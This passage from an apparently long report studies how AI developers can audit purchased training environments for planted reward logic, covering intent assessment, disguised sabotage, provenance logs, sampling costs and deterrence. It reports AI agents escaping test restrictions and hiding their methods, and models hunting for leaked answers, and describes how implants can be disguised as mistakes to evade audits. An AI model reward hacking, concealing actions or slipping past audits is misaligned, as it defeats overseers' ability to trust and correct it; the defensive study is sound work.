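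Ward and colleagues routed rollouts according to the monitor's flags. A developer could instead route them by supplier, which needs no monitor, and give a suspect supplier its own removable neurons. The auditor would then test one trained model with those neurons switched on and off. The rest of the network would be identical in both tests, so the auditor could not mistake differences between seeds for the supplier's effect, and the developer might need only one training run.

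The neurons would also hold legitimate skills learned from the supplier's tasks, so switching them off, like deleting the tasks, could make it hard to tell an implant from a lost skill. The preference might also spread to the rest of the network. While the neurons are on, the model may choose Norvane in another supplier's tasks, where it is sometimes the best offer, and the legitimate rewards for those purchases would strengthen the preference outside those neurons. It is also unclear how well gradient routing would work on a large agent with tasks from a dozen suppliers, because the reinforcement learning experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters and tasks with a single exchange.

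## How can an implant be told from a mistake?

An auditor who finds the Norvane bonus, or traces a model's preference to one supplier, still doesn't know whether anyone put it there on purpose. The difference matters because sabotage would make everything else from that supplier suspect, whereas a mistake calls for a correction and perhaps a refund.

### How common mistakes are

Most faults in purchased environments are probably accidents, because accidents are common. The Avalon-M1 team made hundreds of fixes during one training run, and Rajan found that tests accepted wrong patches in about 7% of the rollouts from one public training set.

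Another example comes from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, which released its MiMo-V2.6 models in September. It also published about 7,000 training tasks with automatic graders, according to ClawBeat's *Xiaomi's affordable flagship AI leads the open models* (2026). *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two thirds of the published environments leaked information through their git logs, which record changes to a code repository. It links to an audit by the evaluation company Vals AI but doesn't explain how the figure was obtained.

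Such a leak can happen by accident. In many coding tasks, a model has to fix a bug that the project's programmers have already fixed. If the supplier copies the repository with its later history, the copy includes the official fix, and the model can look it up. NIST describes the same problem in SWE-bench Verified, where agents found information about the future state of the code by searching its git history.

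Bayes' rule shows how little a common fault reveals about intent. Suppose that one environment in 1,000 contains an implant, that all of those also leak answers, and that two thirds of honest environments do too. Only the two thirds has any basis in evidence. Then

P(implant | leak) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 2/3) ≈ 0.0015

The leak raises the probability of an implant from 0.1% to 0.15%.

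A bonus for one named vendor is much rarer in honest code. Suppose half of all implants take this form, and one honest grader in 500 contains such a bonus, perhaps because a programmer forgot to delete an experiment. Among 2,000 graders, the auditor would then expect about one planted bonus and four innocent ones, so each has a 20% chance of being an implant.

To add further evidence, the auditor can multiply the odds of an implant by a likelihood ratio:

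L = P(evidence | implant) / P(evidence | no implant)

The table does this for three findings, with invented frequencies. Each frequency has to be conditional on the earlier findings, or the auditor will count the same evidence twice.

| Finding | How often with an implant | How often without one | L | Probability of an implant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 0.1% |
| The grader pays a bonus for one named vendor | 50% | 0.2% | 250 | 20% |
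| The supplier's founder owns shares in that vendor | 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% |
| The bonus arrived in a change labeled "fix yen rounding" | 20% | 1% | 20 | 98% |

The result depends heavily on the starting assumption. If only one grader in 100,000 contained an implant, the same three findings would give a 33% probability of an implant. Evidence can also lower the probability. Suppose the auditor finds the bonus and then learns that the line came from an earlier order, for a customer who wanted agents to prefer Norvane. If half of the innocent cases have such an explanation and only 2% of implants do, the probability falls from 20% to 1%.

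Nobody knows what starting probability to assign to a flaw being planted. The lack of public cases suggests a low one, but people do tamper with training data. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories in 2025. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, was trained on this text, and users could then bypass its safety guardrails. That attack used public text, which anyone can edit, whereas a supplier that planted reward logic would risk losing its contracts.

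### Evidence about intent

A reward condition unrelated to the task is suspicious because nobody can explain it as an attempt to score the task. In one experiment, the AI company Prime Intellect asked a model to write prose on subjects such as exercise and secretly rewarded the word "silver". Since silver had nothing to do with the assignments, the researchers could tell when the model had found the hidden reward by seeing the word appear.

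Rewards unrelated to the task can also arise by accident. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how ChatGPT came to mention goblins and gremlins so often. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Models trained with this reward model learned the habit, and new models picked it up when OpenAI trained them on those models' outputs. An auditor who saw only the scores would have found the same unrelated reward across many subjects and might have suspected an implant.

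The Norvane bonus differs from the goblins in two ways. Somebody has to type a vendor's name into code, whereas a trained grader can pick up a preference that nobody chose. Unlike the goblins, the bonus also benefits a specific vendor. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that a specific beneficiary gives defenders a "foothold" that they lack when a model goes wrong by accident. An obscure beneficiary is stronger evidence of an implant, because a grader that accepts only the most popular cloud service may just reflect what its programmer had installed.

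Repeated rules are useful evidence of intent if they were written separately. One faulty build script could have put the same leak into thousands of MiMo tasks, so the number of leaks is weak evidence of intent. If the grader for a purchasing task adds a bonus for Norvane and a rubric for an unrelated writing task also favors it in different words, copying is a much less likely explanation.

Signs of concealment can be even stronger evidence of intent. In Volkswagen's engine software, the check that recognized emissions tests had a misleading label. A grader that behaves differently during an audit would also be hard to explain as a mistake. Xiaomi, by contrast, published its tasks for anyone to inspect, which is mild evidence against a deliberate plan.

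The change history can show whether someone added the rule after the buyer accepted the grader, and whether that person was assigned to work on the file. But it identifies only an account, which someone else may have been using.

### Code written to look like a mistake

A careful saboteur would avoid leaving most of this evidence. The Underhanded C Contest, which Scott Craver of Binghamton University has run since 2005, challenged programmers to do that. According to its *FAQ*, it was inspired by an earlier contest to write a vote-counting program that miscounted only on election day.

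*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) describes a round about nuclear disarmament that drew more than 40 entries. Each program had to compare a warhead's radiation readings with a reference and return 1 for a match or 0 otherwise, much as a grader compares an attempt with a reference solution. The program also had to accept a fake warhead under conditions that a cheating country could arrange. Entrants earned more points if a bug, once discovered, was "plausibly deniable as an innocent programming error".

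Linus Åkesson won with about 60 lines of code. Two parts of the program used different sizes for the same type of number, so the comparison ignored half of the readings and shrank the differences among the rest. The remaining code implemented a standard method and contained nothing suspicious. A reviewer who found the mismatch could easily have taken it for carelessness.

Testing could still have exposed the fault. Altering the readings in the second half should have changed how well the two sets matched, but it had almost no effect. An auditor can test a grader in the same way, by changing something that should affect the score and checking whether it does.

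Another entry worked normally until it had run many times, so an auditor who restarts the grader before every test could miss a similar fault. Two others misbehaved only if the number of available processors changed during the calculation. Replaying training inputs would not reproduce the fault unless the buyer had also recorded the state of the machine.

Sabotage that can pass as a mistake is hard to write. The Christian Science Monitor's *How developing and disguising software bugs can help cybersecurity* reports Craver's view that fewer than half the entries would fool him in a real inspection. Many were suspiciously long or convoluted for such simple jobs. But the judges knew that every program contained a planted bug, while an auditor doesn't know whether a purchased grader contains one.

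A genuine mistake can be as useful to an attacker as a planted flaw. Craver's favorite example is a flaw that Harri Hursti found in Diebold voting machines in 2005. Before an election, the machines checked that the total number of votes was zero, but not that each candidate had zero votes. One candidate could start with 500 votes and another with minus 500, giving the first a lead of 1,000. Craver considers the flaw unintentional, but someone who knew about it could have used it to steal an election.

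If an implant's code is as likely to appear in an honest grader as in a sabotaged one, L is 1, and finding the code does not change the odds that it was planted. Only evidence from outside the code, such as a payment or an incriminating message, can settle the question. A buyer usually has no right to search a supplier's accounts or email, so it may never be able to prove that a careful implant was deliberate.

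### Why the buyer should remove it anyway

A reward has the same effect on the model whether someone planted it or made a mistake. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested leading coding models on new problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find it, especially on the hardest problems. The models searched the repository's history, then git's stored data, then the rest of the file system for a newer copy of the code or hidden tests. Gui argues that they learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. Tests on finished models can't confirm where the habit came from, but the explanation is plausible and doesn't require anyone to have planted the leaks deliberately.

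Removing the tasks also costs little compared with the possible damage. At the prices Barber and Denain collected, the 40 Norvane tasks cost between $8,000 and $80,000. A 20% chance of sabotage is more than enough reason to discard them, though it is far too low to justify a public accusation.

### Records that could answer the question

If the buyer discovers the bonus six months after training, it needs to know who added the line, whether the line was there when the auditor first read the grader, and which models trained on it.

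The supplier should provide the full source code and its change history. Git lets a programmer set the author and date of a change and rewrite history, so the buyer should save its own copy at each delivery. The buyer must also keep the history of a coding task's repository away from the model to avoid repeating the leak in the MiMo tasks.

The buyer can record a cryptographic hash of each version, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing one character changes the hash, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly make two different files with the same hash. If the hash of the grader used in training matches that of the audited copy, the two files are the same, but the match doesn't show that the audited copy was free of planted logic.

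For compiled files, the buyer also needs a reproducible build, one where anyone who compiles the source in the specified way gets an identical file. Otherwise the supplier could show the auditor clean source code and deliver a program built from different source.

A log can then record which version of each task and grader entered training, and when. To make tampering visible, each entry can include the hash of everything before it:

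hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Altering an early entry changes every later hash. An insider who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the buyer should regularly give the latest hash to someone outside the company.

In a January 2026 research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson argued for tamper-proof tracking of all training data. His main concern is a future model that secretly serves one person and is capable enough to pass that loyalty on to its successors. He proposes that developers also audit trained models and prevent anyone from swapping a widely used model for another. Tracking would make it harder to slip in unrecorded data, and auditors could search the saved data after training. He suspects that leading developers do only the audits, and expects that audits and protection against swapping will not be enough without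 the data records.

Davidson also thought that, at the time, audits could probably catch a secret loyalty without access to the model's internals. Lamerton and Roger's results are less encouraging, at least for loyalties that appear only in narrow circumstances.

### How much of the audit to keep secret

Davidson suggests that developers may need to restrict information about how they filter data and audit models. An attacker who can run the developer's filter can keep revising the poisoned data until it passes. A supplier with a copy of the buyer's checks could do the same with a grader, and detection rates measured on earlier implants would no longer apply. Detailed rejection notes also help an attacker, but honest suppliers need them to fix mistakes, so the buyer can describe the fault without revealing its detection method.

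If the whole audit is secret, however, nobody outside can tell whether it works, and a dishonest employee who helped design it still knows how to avoid it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, notes that most outside auditors are already limited to sending a model questions, the same access as the team that failed to find the hidden objective in the 2025 auditing game.

In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that outside evaluation has to protect both developers' and evaluators' information. They point out that evaluators also have secrets, such as test questions that lose their value once developers see them.

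A buyer could publish its general methods and the share of harmless test implants that its auditors found, while showing the specific tasks, features and test prompts only to an outside reviewer. This seems better than complete secrecy, since most of what a supplier could exploit is in those details. The buyer could also give the reviewer a hash of the audit plan before a delivery arrives and the plan itself afterward, so the reviewer could confirm that nobody had rewritten it to suit the results.

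The auditor's tools need protection too. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists the integrity of these tools among five research priorities. It calls for governments to obtain evaluation tools independently of the systems they evaluate, because an attacker could tamper with both. It cites an experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier used as a safety filter. For the same reason, a buyer should not rely on a supplier's own checking tool to clear that supplier's graders.

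### What to do after a finding

The buyer should immediately stop training on the supplier's tasks. It should also save the delivered files, their hashes and the training logs before contacting the supplier, because a well-meant correction could overwrite the evidence. Once the auditor knows how the rule got there, the buyer may be able to resume training on tasks that came from other people and other code.

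The auditor can find the models to recheck in the training log. Now that the auditor knows the trigger, a few dozen Swiss franc prompts can replace more than 100,000 ordinary ones in testing them. The buyer should also test any model trained on an affected model's outputs, because the goblin habit spread that way.

If a model has learned the preference, more training on clean tasks may not remove it, as Boisvert and colleagues found with their data leak. Retraining from a checkpoint that predates the supplier's tasks is safer but may be expensive.

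Other buyers may have the same grader because many contracts are non-exclusive. A warning to them can give the file's hash, the condition that triggers the logic, and its effect, without alleging sabotage. The hash alone isn't enough because the supplier may have sent each customer a slightly different file. Banerjee and Aarne propose a center, set up through the US Department of Homeland Security, where leading AI developers and national security agencies would share information about threats. CMLKevin and Sun plan regular public reports on faulty environments and want to place auditors inside Chinese labs, which they say assign too few people to the problem.

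No published standard, contract or lab policy appears to require these steps for purchased environments, although supplier contracts are mostly private. Banerjee and Aarne point out that RAND, a research organization, has published a framework for protecting model weights from theft, but that no equivalent exists for tampering. They recommend that NIST write voluntary guidance. In the meantime, a buyer can use the purchase contract to require source code with its full history, notice of every change, reproducible builds and cooperation with an investigation.

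## What fraction of a training mix can realistically be audited?

Hashing a delivery takes seconds, but a supplier ablation takes several training runs, so no developer will apply every check to every task. An auditor who inspects only some tasks can still have a good chance of finding an implant, and a short formula gives the number to inspect.

### How large the sample has to be

Suppose a supplier has planted logic in k tasks, and an auditor inspects a random share f of all the tasks. When the auditor inspects a planted task, the chance of recognizing the implant is s. Each implant then escapes with probability 1 − fs. If the escapes are independent, the chance of catching at least one implant is about

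1 − (1 − fs)ᵏ

For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 40 Norvane tasks, fs, the fraction of tasks inspected times the chance of recognizing an implant, must be about 0.072. An auditor who recognizes every implant therefore needs to inspect about 144 of the 2,000 tasks, and one who misses half needs to inspect about 289.

| Planted tasks | Share to inspect if the auditor recognizes every implant | Share to inspect if the auditor misses half |
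|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 14.4% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 3.0% |

The share to inspect stays the same as the mix grows, so the workload grows in proportion. With ten planted tasks, an auditor needs to inspect about 520 tasks in a package of 2,000 and about 260,000 in a mix of a million. The share is roughly 3/(k × s). Finding one planted task is usually enough, because the auditor can then search every other file for the Norvane line.

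The chance of catching an implant depends only on the product of f, the fraction of tasks checked, and s, the chance that a check detects an implant when there is one. A weak check on every task can therefore be as good as a strong check on a few. If 40 of 2,000 tasks contain implants, a language model that detects one implant in ten has a 98.5% chance of catching at least one when run on all the tasks. A person who detects every implant would have to read 200 tasks to do as well.

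That calculation is too optimistic if the implants are copies of one rule. A model that misses the rule in one task will probably miss it in the other 39. In the extreme case, the model flags either all 40 or none, and the chance of detecting any is 10% instead of 98.5%. Using different kinds of checks helps, since a rule that looks innocent to a reader may still show up when the auditor swaps vendors.

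### Tasks, graders and environments

The auditor also has to decide what counts as one item. The shared Norvane grader is a single file to read, but 2,000 coding tasks might come with 2,000 separate sets of tests.

Zarov and colleagues trained Avalon-M1 in 147 environments containing 2,201,439 tasks. If reading one environment's grading code took two working days, one person could read the code for all of them in a little over a year. Reading the tasks at two hours each would take that person more than 2,400 years. Reading only the grading code would miss a rule hidden in one task's tests, rubric or lookup table, though a script could compare those files across tasks and pick out the unusual ones.

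A random draw from the task list can also underrepresent the tasks that matter most. About 85% of the Avalon-M1 tasks belonged to 22 science and education environments, while four industrial environments held 199 tasks in total. The training software chose an environment first and then a task within it. If it had visited every environment equally often, the average industrial task would have received about 1,700 times as many attempts as the average science task. An implant in a small environment can therefore do more damage, so an auditor should sample from the planned training schedule, or from the rollouts once training begins.

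Some task sets contain tasks that no human has ever read. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) describes a pipeline that produced 32,079 coding tasks in 20 programming languages, plus more than 120,000 others, without manual verification. When Zarov and colleagues trained on tasks from this set, they found that every failed submission returned the names of the hidden tests. Reading the feedback from one failed attempt would have been enough to find this fault, without sampling thousands of tasks.

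### What audits have cost so far

Automated checks are cheap. Rajan spent $14.36 on model calls, about 29 cents a task, to attack 49 coding tasks and compare the resulting patches with the reference solutions. Checking 400 rewarded rollouts from another public training set cost $2.51, less than a cent each.

Reading tasks with a language model costs about the same. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used five models to look for contradictions between the instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software set-up of 50 bioinformatics tasks, for under $15 in total. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit of this kind. It used an agent to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, at roughly 60 cents each, and reported a major fault in 25.7% of them.

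Attacking and repairing a grader costs more. Zhong and colleagues used three models to look for exploits in 1,968 terminal tasks, then checked by hand the first 49 environments that appeared hackable and found no false alarms. They ran their full loop, in which one model attacks a grader and another patches it, on up to 177 tasks. The loop and its tests cost about $5,000 in model calls, or at least $28 a task. One of the benchmarks also took two days on eight GPUs. The attackers tried to score without doing the task, so they could have missed a planted bonus for valid work.

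Human review is by far the most expensive part of an audit. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair of a benchmark of 731 coding tasks. AI agents flagged 200 tasks in the last round of audits, and 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours judging the flags. That averages about 33 minutes per task across the whole benchmark, or two hours per flagged task. The second figure is a better guide to how long a human inspection takes, because the engineers did not have to judge the other 531 tasks in that step.

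Even careful audits missed many flaws. In a final review, Dan's team individually edited 323 of the 531 unflagged tasks, though most of those edits were technical changes to grading files. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark and found that 23 still accepted a wrong solution. One such solution was a security option that rejected only the two inputs used in the tests.

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had already gone through human review, AI-assisted review and deliberate attacks. One test required the agent to leave a database file unchanged down to the last byte, although the instructions never mentioned this. A saboteur might plant the same kind of hidden requirement. Measured against the final list of repairs, the automated part of the audit detected 71.4% of the faults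 with a precision of 57.1%, which is consistent with 20 correct flags out of 35. These figures may overstate the method's accuracy, because it helped produce the list. Wang and colleagues tested their agent against fixes that the benchmark's maintainers had proposed independently, and it found 14 of 21 faults.

A second auditor may add less than you would expect for its cost. In Buchanan and colleagues' study, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI usually put a task in the same category, with an agreement score of 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Tu and colleagues' study, however, five models together found 83.3% of the faults that experts had identified in one benchmark, while Claude Opus 4.6 alone found 54.2% with the same method.

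All these audits looked for accidental faults, so their costs should be treated as a lower bound for finding implants. Nobody had hidden the faults, and the auditors knew which kinds were common. A buyer can estimate its own s by planting harmless test implants, but a small trial gives an imprecise estimate. If the auditors found 10 of 20, s could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. At 27%, a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 40 Norvane tasks would require inspecting about 530 tasks, compared with 289 at 50%. Real implants might also be better hidden than the test ones.

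### Scaling up to a billion-dollar budget

According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, or fewer if some of the money went to separate charges for environments or to exclusive contracts. A developer also trains on tasks it has built or downloaded, so its whole mix could be larger.

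The table applies the costs above to a purchase of that size, assuming a reviewer costs $100 an hour and spends two hours on each task.

| Check | 500,000 tasks | 5 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads every task, at $0.30–$0.60 each | $150,000–$300,000 | $1.5–$3 million |
| Models attack and patch every grader, at $28 each | $14 million | $140 million |
| People review every task | $100 million | $1 billion |
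| People review a random 3% | $3 million | $30 million |

Reviewing everything automatically would cost at most 0.3% of the budget. Reviewing everything by hand would cost 10% to 100% of the budget and take about 560 to 5,600 people a full year. A 3% sample would need 17 reviewers for the smaller purchase and 167 for the larger.

These costs look smaller beside the cost of training. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers use about $2,400 of computing power on each task during reinforcement learning. Two hours of human review would add about 8% to that, and an automated reading less than 0.03%. At that rate, training on 5 million tasks would take $12 billion of computing power, which is probably too much for one developer. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for all of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026.

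A team of 17 reviewers could therefore cover about 3% of the smaller purchase in a year, or 0.3% of the larger one. If they recognized half of the implants they read, their chances of finding at least one would be:

| Planted tasks in the whole purchase | 3% of 500,000 tasks reviewed | 0.3% of 5 million tasks reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45% | 6% |
| 200 | 95% | 26% |

Laboratory attacks on language models have worked with about 200 poisoned tasks. Reviewers who sampled evenly from a very large purchase would probably miss an attack of that size, so they need to use automated checks to decide where to look.

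### The cost of false alarms

People have to review everything that automated checks flag, including the false positives. Language-model auditors had a precision of 4.5% in Zhang's test, which means reviewers would read about 22 flags for every real case. At two hours per flag and $100 an hour, each real case would take 44 hours to find and cost $4,400, which a developer could easily afford.

But precision falls as implants become rarer. Suppose a check detects half of 200 implants and wrongly flags 1% of clean tasks:

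| | 500,000 tasks | 5 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Real implants flagged | 100 | 100 |
| False alarms | about 5,000 | about 50,000 |
| Precision | 2% | 0.2% |
| Hours to read every flag | about 10,000 | about 100,000 |

The reviewers could stop well before reading every flag. If they read the flags in random order, they would reach the first real implant after about 50 flags (100 hours of work) in the smaller purchase and about 500 flags (1,000 hours) in the larger one. They could then search for copies of the same rule, but they would need to keep reading to find anything different that a second supplier had planted.

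Grouping the flags saves more time. A thousand tasks generated from one template may all raise the same flag, and a reviewer can resolve it by reading one or two of them. Zhong and colleagues found that similar exploits recurred across tasks and benchmarks, and that tasks with a common grader could share fixes to it. The final version of one grader included code that models had written while working on 13 other tasks.

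Many flags that don't lead to an implant are still worth reading. Dan and colleagues repaired 68 and discarded 89 of the 200 tasks that AI agents flagged in the coding benchmark. A developer already has reason to pay for this work because faulty tasks waste training, and looking for implants only adds the question of who would benefit from each fault.

### Checks for everything, for a sample and for a few suppliers

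A developer can realistically run quick automated checks on its entire mix. Some are very simple, such as hashing the files, confirming that scores stay within the specified range, and checking that the reference solution passes and an empty attempt fails. Dan and colleagues ran the reference-solution and empty-attempt checks on all 642 tasks in their final set. Zarov and colleagues also recommend testing attempts that always give the same answer, which should score close to zero. In one of their environments, printing "error" for every input earned 75% as much as the best honest attempt.

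To detect rules that keep every score within the specified range, auditors need the altered-input tests and a language model that compares each scoring condition with the specification. Running a grader repeatedly is usually affordable. If a coding task's tests take a minute, ten runs on each of a million tasks would take about 170,000 processor-hours, which is little compared with the computing used in a large training run.

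Checks on rollouts can also cover everything, and they can find faults that reading misses. Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before training but first noticed many kinds of fault in the rollouts. They call the model in training "the most thorough auditor" because it makes many attempts and benefits from any weakness. Dan and colleagues studied agents' failed attempts and found 39 faulty tasks that an audit of the written material had missed. To catch a planted bonus for good work, the developer would also have to test whether irrelevant features predict the score.

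Auditors can read only a sample of the training mix, and they can use independent graders only on a sample if those graders need newly commissioned reference solutions. One of Dan and colleagues' methods is worth using on that sample. After repairing a task, they gave the new instructions to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, and they kept the repair only if the engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. The same procedure could expose a planted requirement, such as an insecure setting that the instructions never mention, because an honest programmer wouldn't think to add it and would fail the tests. It would miss a bonus added on top of a passing score.

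Ablations are practical for only a few suppliers. At $2,400 a task, training on the 2,000 purchasing tasks takes about $4.8 million of computing power. Four runs of each version would cost about $38 million, even if the buyer trained on nothing else, compared with at most $4 million for the package itself. With the 175-fold saving reported in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, the eight runs would cost about $220,000 on a smaller model. It makes sense to reserve ablations for suppliers with a suspicious finding, a very large share of the mix, or a grader the buyer cannot read.

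| Coverage | Checks |
|---|---|
| Every task | File hashes, score ranges, simple test attempts, altered inputs where the grader is fast, a language model's comparison of the code with the specification, checks on rollouts |
| Roughly 0.3–3% of tasks | Human reading, blind solutions, newly commissioned reference solutions |
| A few suppliers | Ablations, detailed examination of the change history |

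Shared grading code is an exception to the second row. There are few enough shared graders that people can read all of them, even when they can read only a small fraction of the tasks.

### Choosing which tasks to read

An auditor who can guess where the implants are needs to read fewer tasks. Suppose 32 of the 40 Norvane tasks are among the 500 that the auditor considers riskiest. An auditor who recognizes every implant would then have a 95% chance of finding at least one after reading 45 of those 500 tasks. Sampling randomly from the whole package, the auditor would have to read 144 tasks for the same chance.

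Several features could raise a task's priority:

- The supplier is new, or has changed the grader since the last audit.
- The task has its own scoring code, a compiled file or a lookup table.
- The training schedule gives the task an unusually large number of attempts.
- An automated check has flagged it, or an independent grader disagrees with its scores.
- The task lets the agent choose between companies, products or software libraries.

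A supplier that learns these rules can put its implants in the tasks the auditor considers safe, so the auditor should also read some of those. With time for 145 tasks, the auditor might read 100 from the riskiest 500 and 45 at random from the other 1,500. If 32 of the 40 implants were in the risky group, the chance of finding at least one would be above 99%. If all 40 were in the other group, the chance would still be about 70%, compared with zero if the auditor read only risky tasks.

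### Random inspections as a deterrent

The risk of an inspection might also discourage a supplier from planting anything. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) analyzes when this works. Its model is about AI agents that can break rules and hide the evidence, not about suppliers, so applying it to purchased environments takes some care.

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped their restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Many of the agents already had the answers but kept attacking because they expected a check on how they had found them and were trying to defeat it. OpenAI's grader made no such check. Expecting one led the agents to conceal what they had done but did not stop them from doing it.

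In the paper's model, rare random audits can deter every kind of agent under three conditions. The evidence must survive attempts to hide it, the agent must be unable to find out in advance what the auditor will check, and the penalty must be able to exceed the loss of the reward for the task. The reasoning carries over to a supplier in a simple calculation. Let G be what the supplier gains from the implant, c the cost of disguising it, d the chance that an inspection sees through the disguise, and F the penalty. Planting the implant doesn't pay if the probability of an inspection is greater than

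(G − c) / (d × F)

The supplier will choose whichever disguise makes this number largest. Here is an invented case with a gain of $200,000 and a penalty of $1 million, the loss of a large contract:

| Disguise | Cost to the supplier | Chance that an inspection sees through it | Inspection probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 80% | 25% |
| Looks like a leftover experiment | $10,000 | 40% | 48% |
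| Looks like a rounding mistake | $50,000 | 10% | 150% |

In the last row, even inspecting every delivery would not deter the supplier. A penalty of $10 million would lower the required probability to 15%. If the supplier could hide the evidence completely for less than $200,000, no penalty would deter it.

A developer can set very large penalties for its own AI agents because it writes their training objective. It has much less power over a supplier. A startup with 20 employees can't pay more than it has, and a court may require proof of intent, which a well-disguised implant is designed not to leave. Losing the contract matters less to a contractor who wrote 40 tasks and has already moved on.

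A buyer can store and hash a delivery before randomly choosing which tasks to audit, by which time the supplier can no longer change the files. It can also keep old deliveries and inspect them again when better auditing models become available, so the supplier has to worry about future inspections too. Neither method works for a grader on the supplier's server, where the buyer would have to mix its test attempts with ordinary training requests and make them look the same.

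Gans and Holden also find that stronger auditing makes those who still break the rules hide their actions more carefully, so auditors may catch a smaller share of them. If a developer doubles its inspections and finds fewer implants, suppliers may have stopped planting them or become better at hiding them, and the developer can't tell which from the number of discoveries alone.
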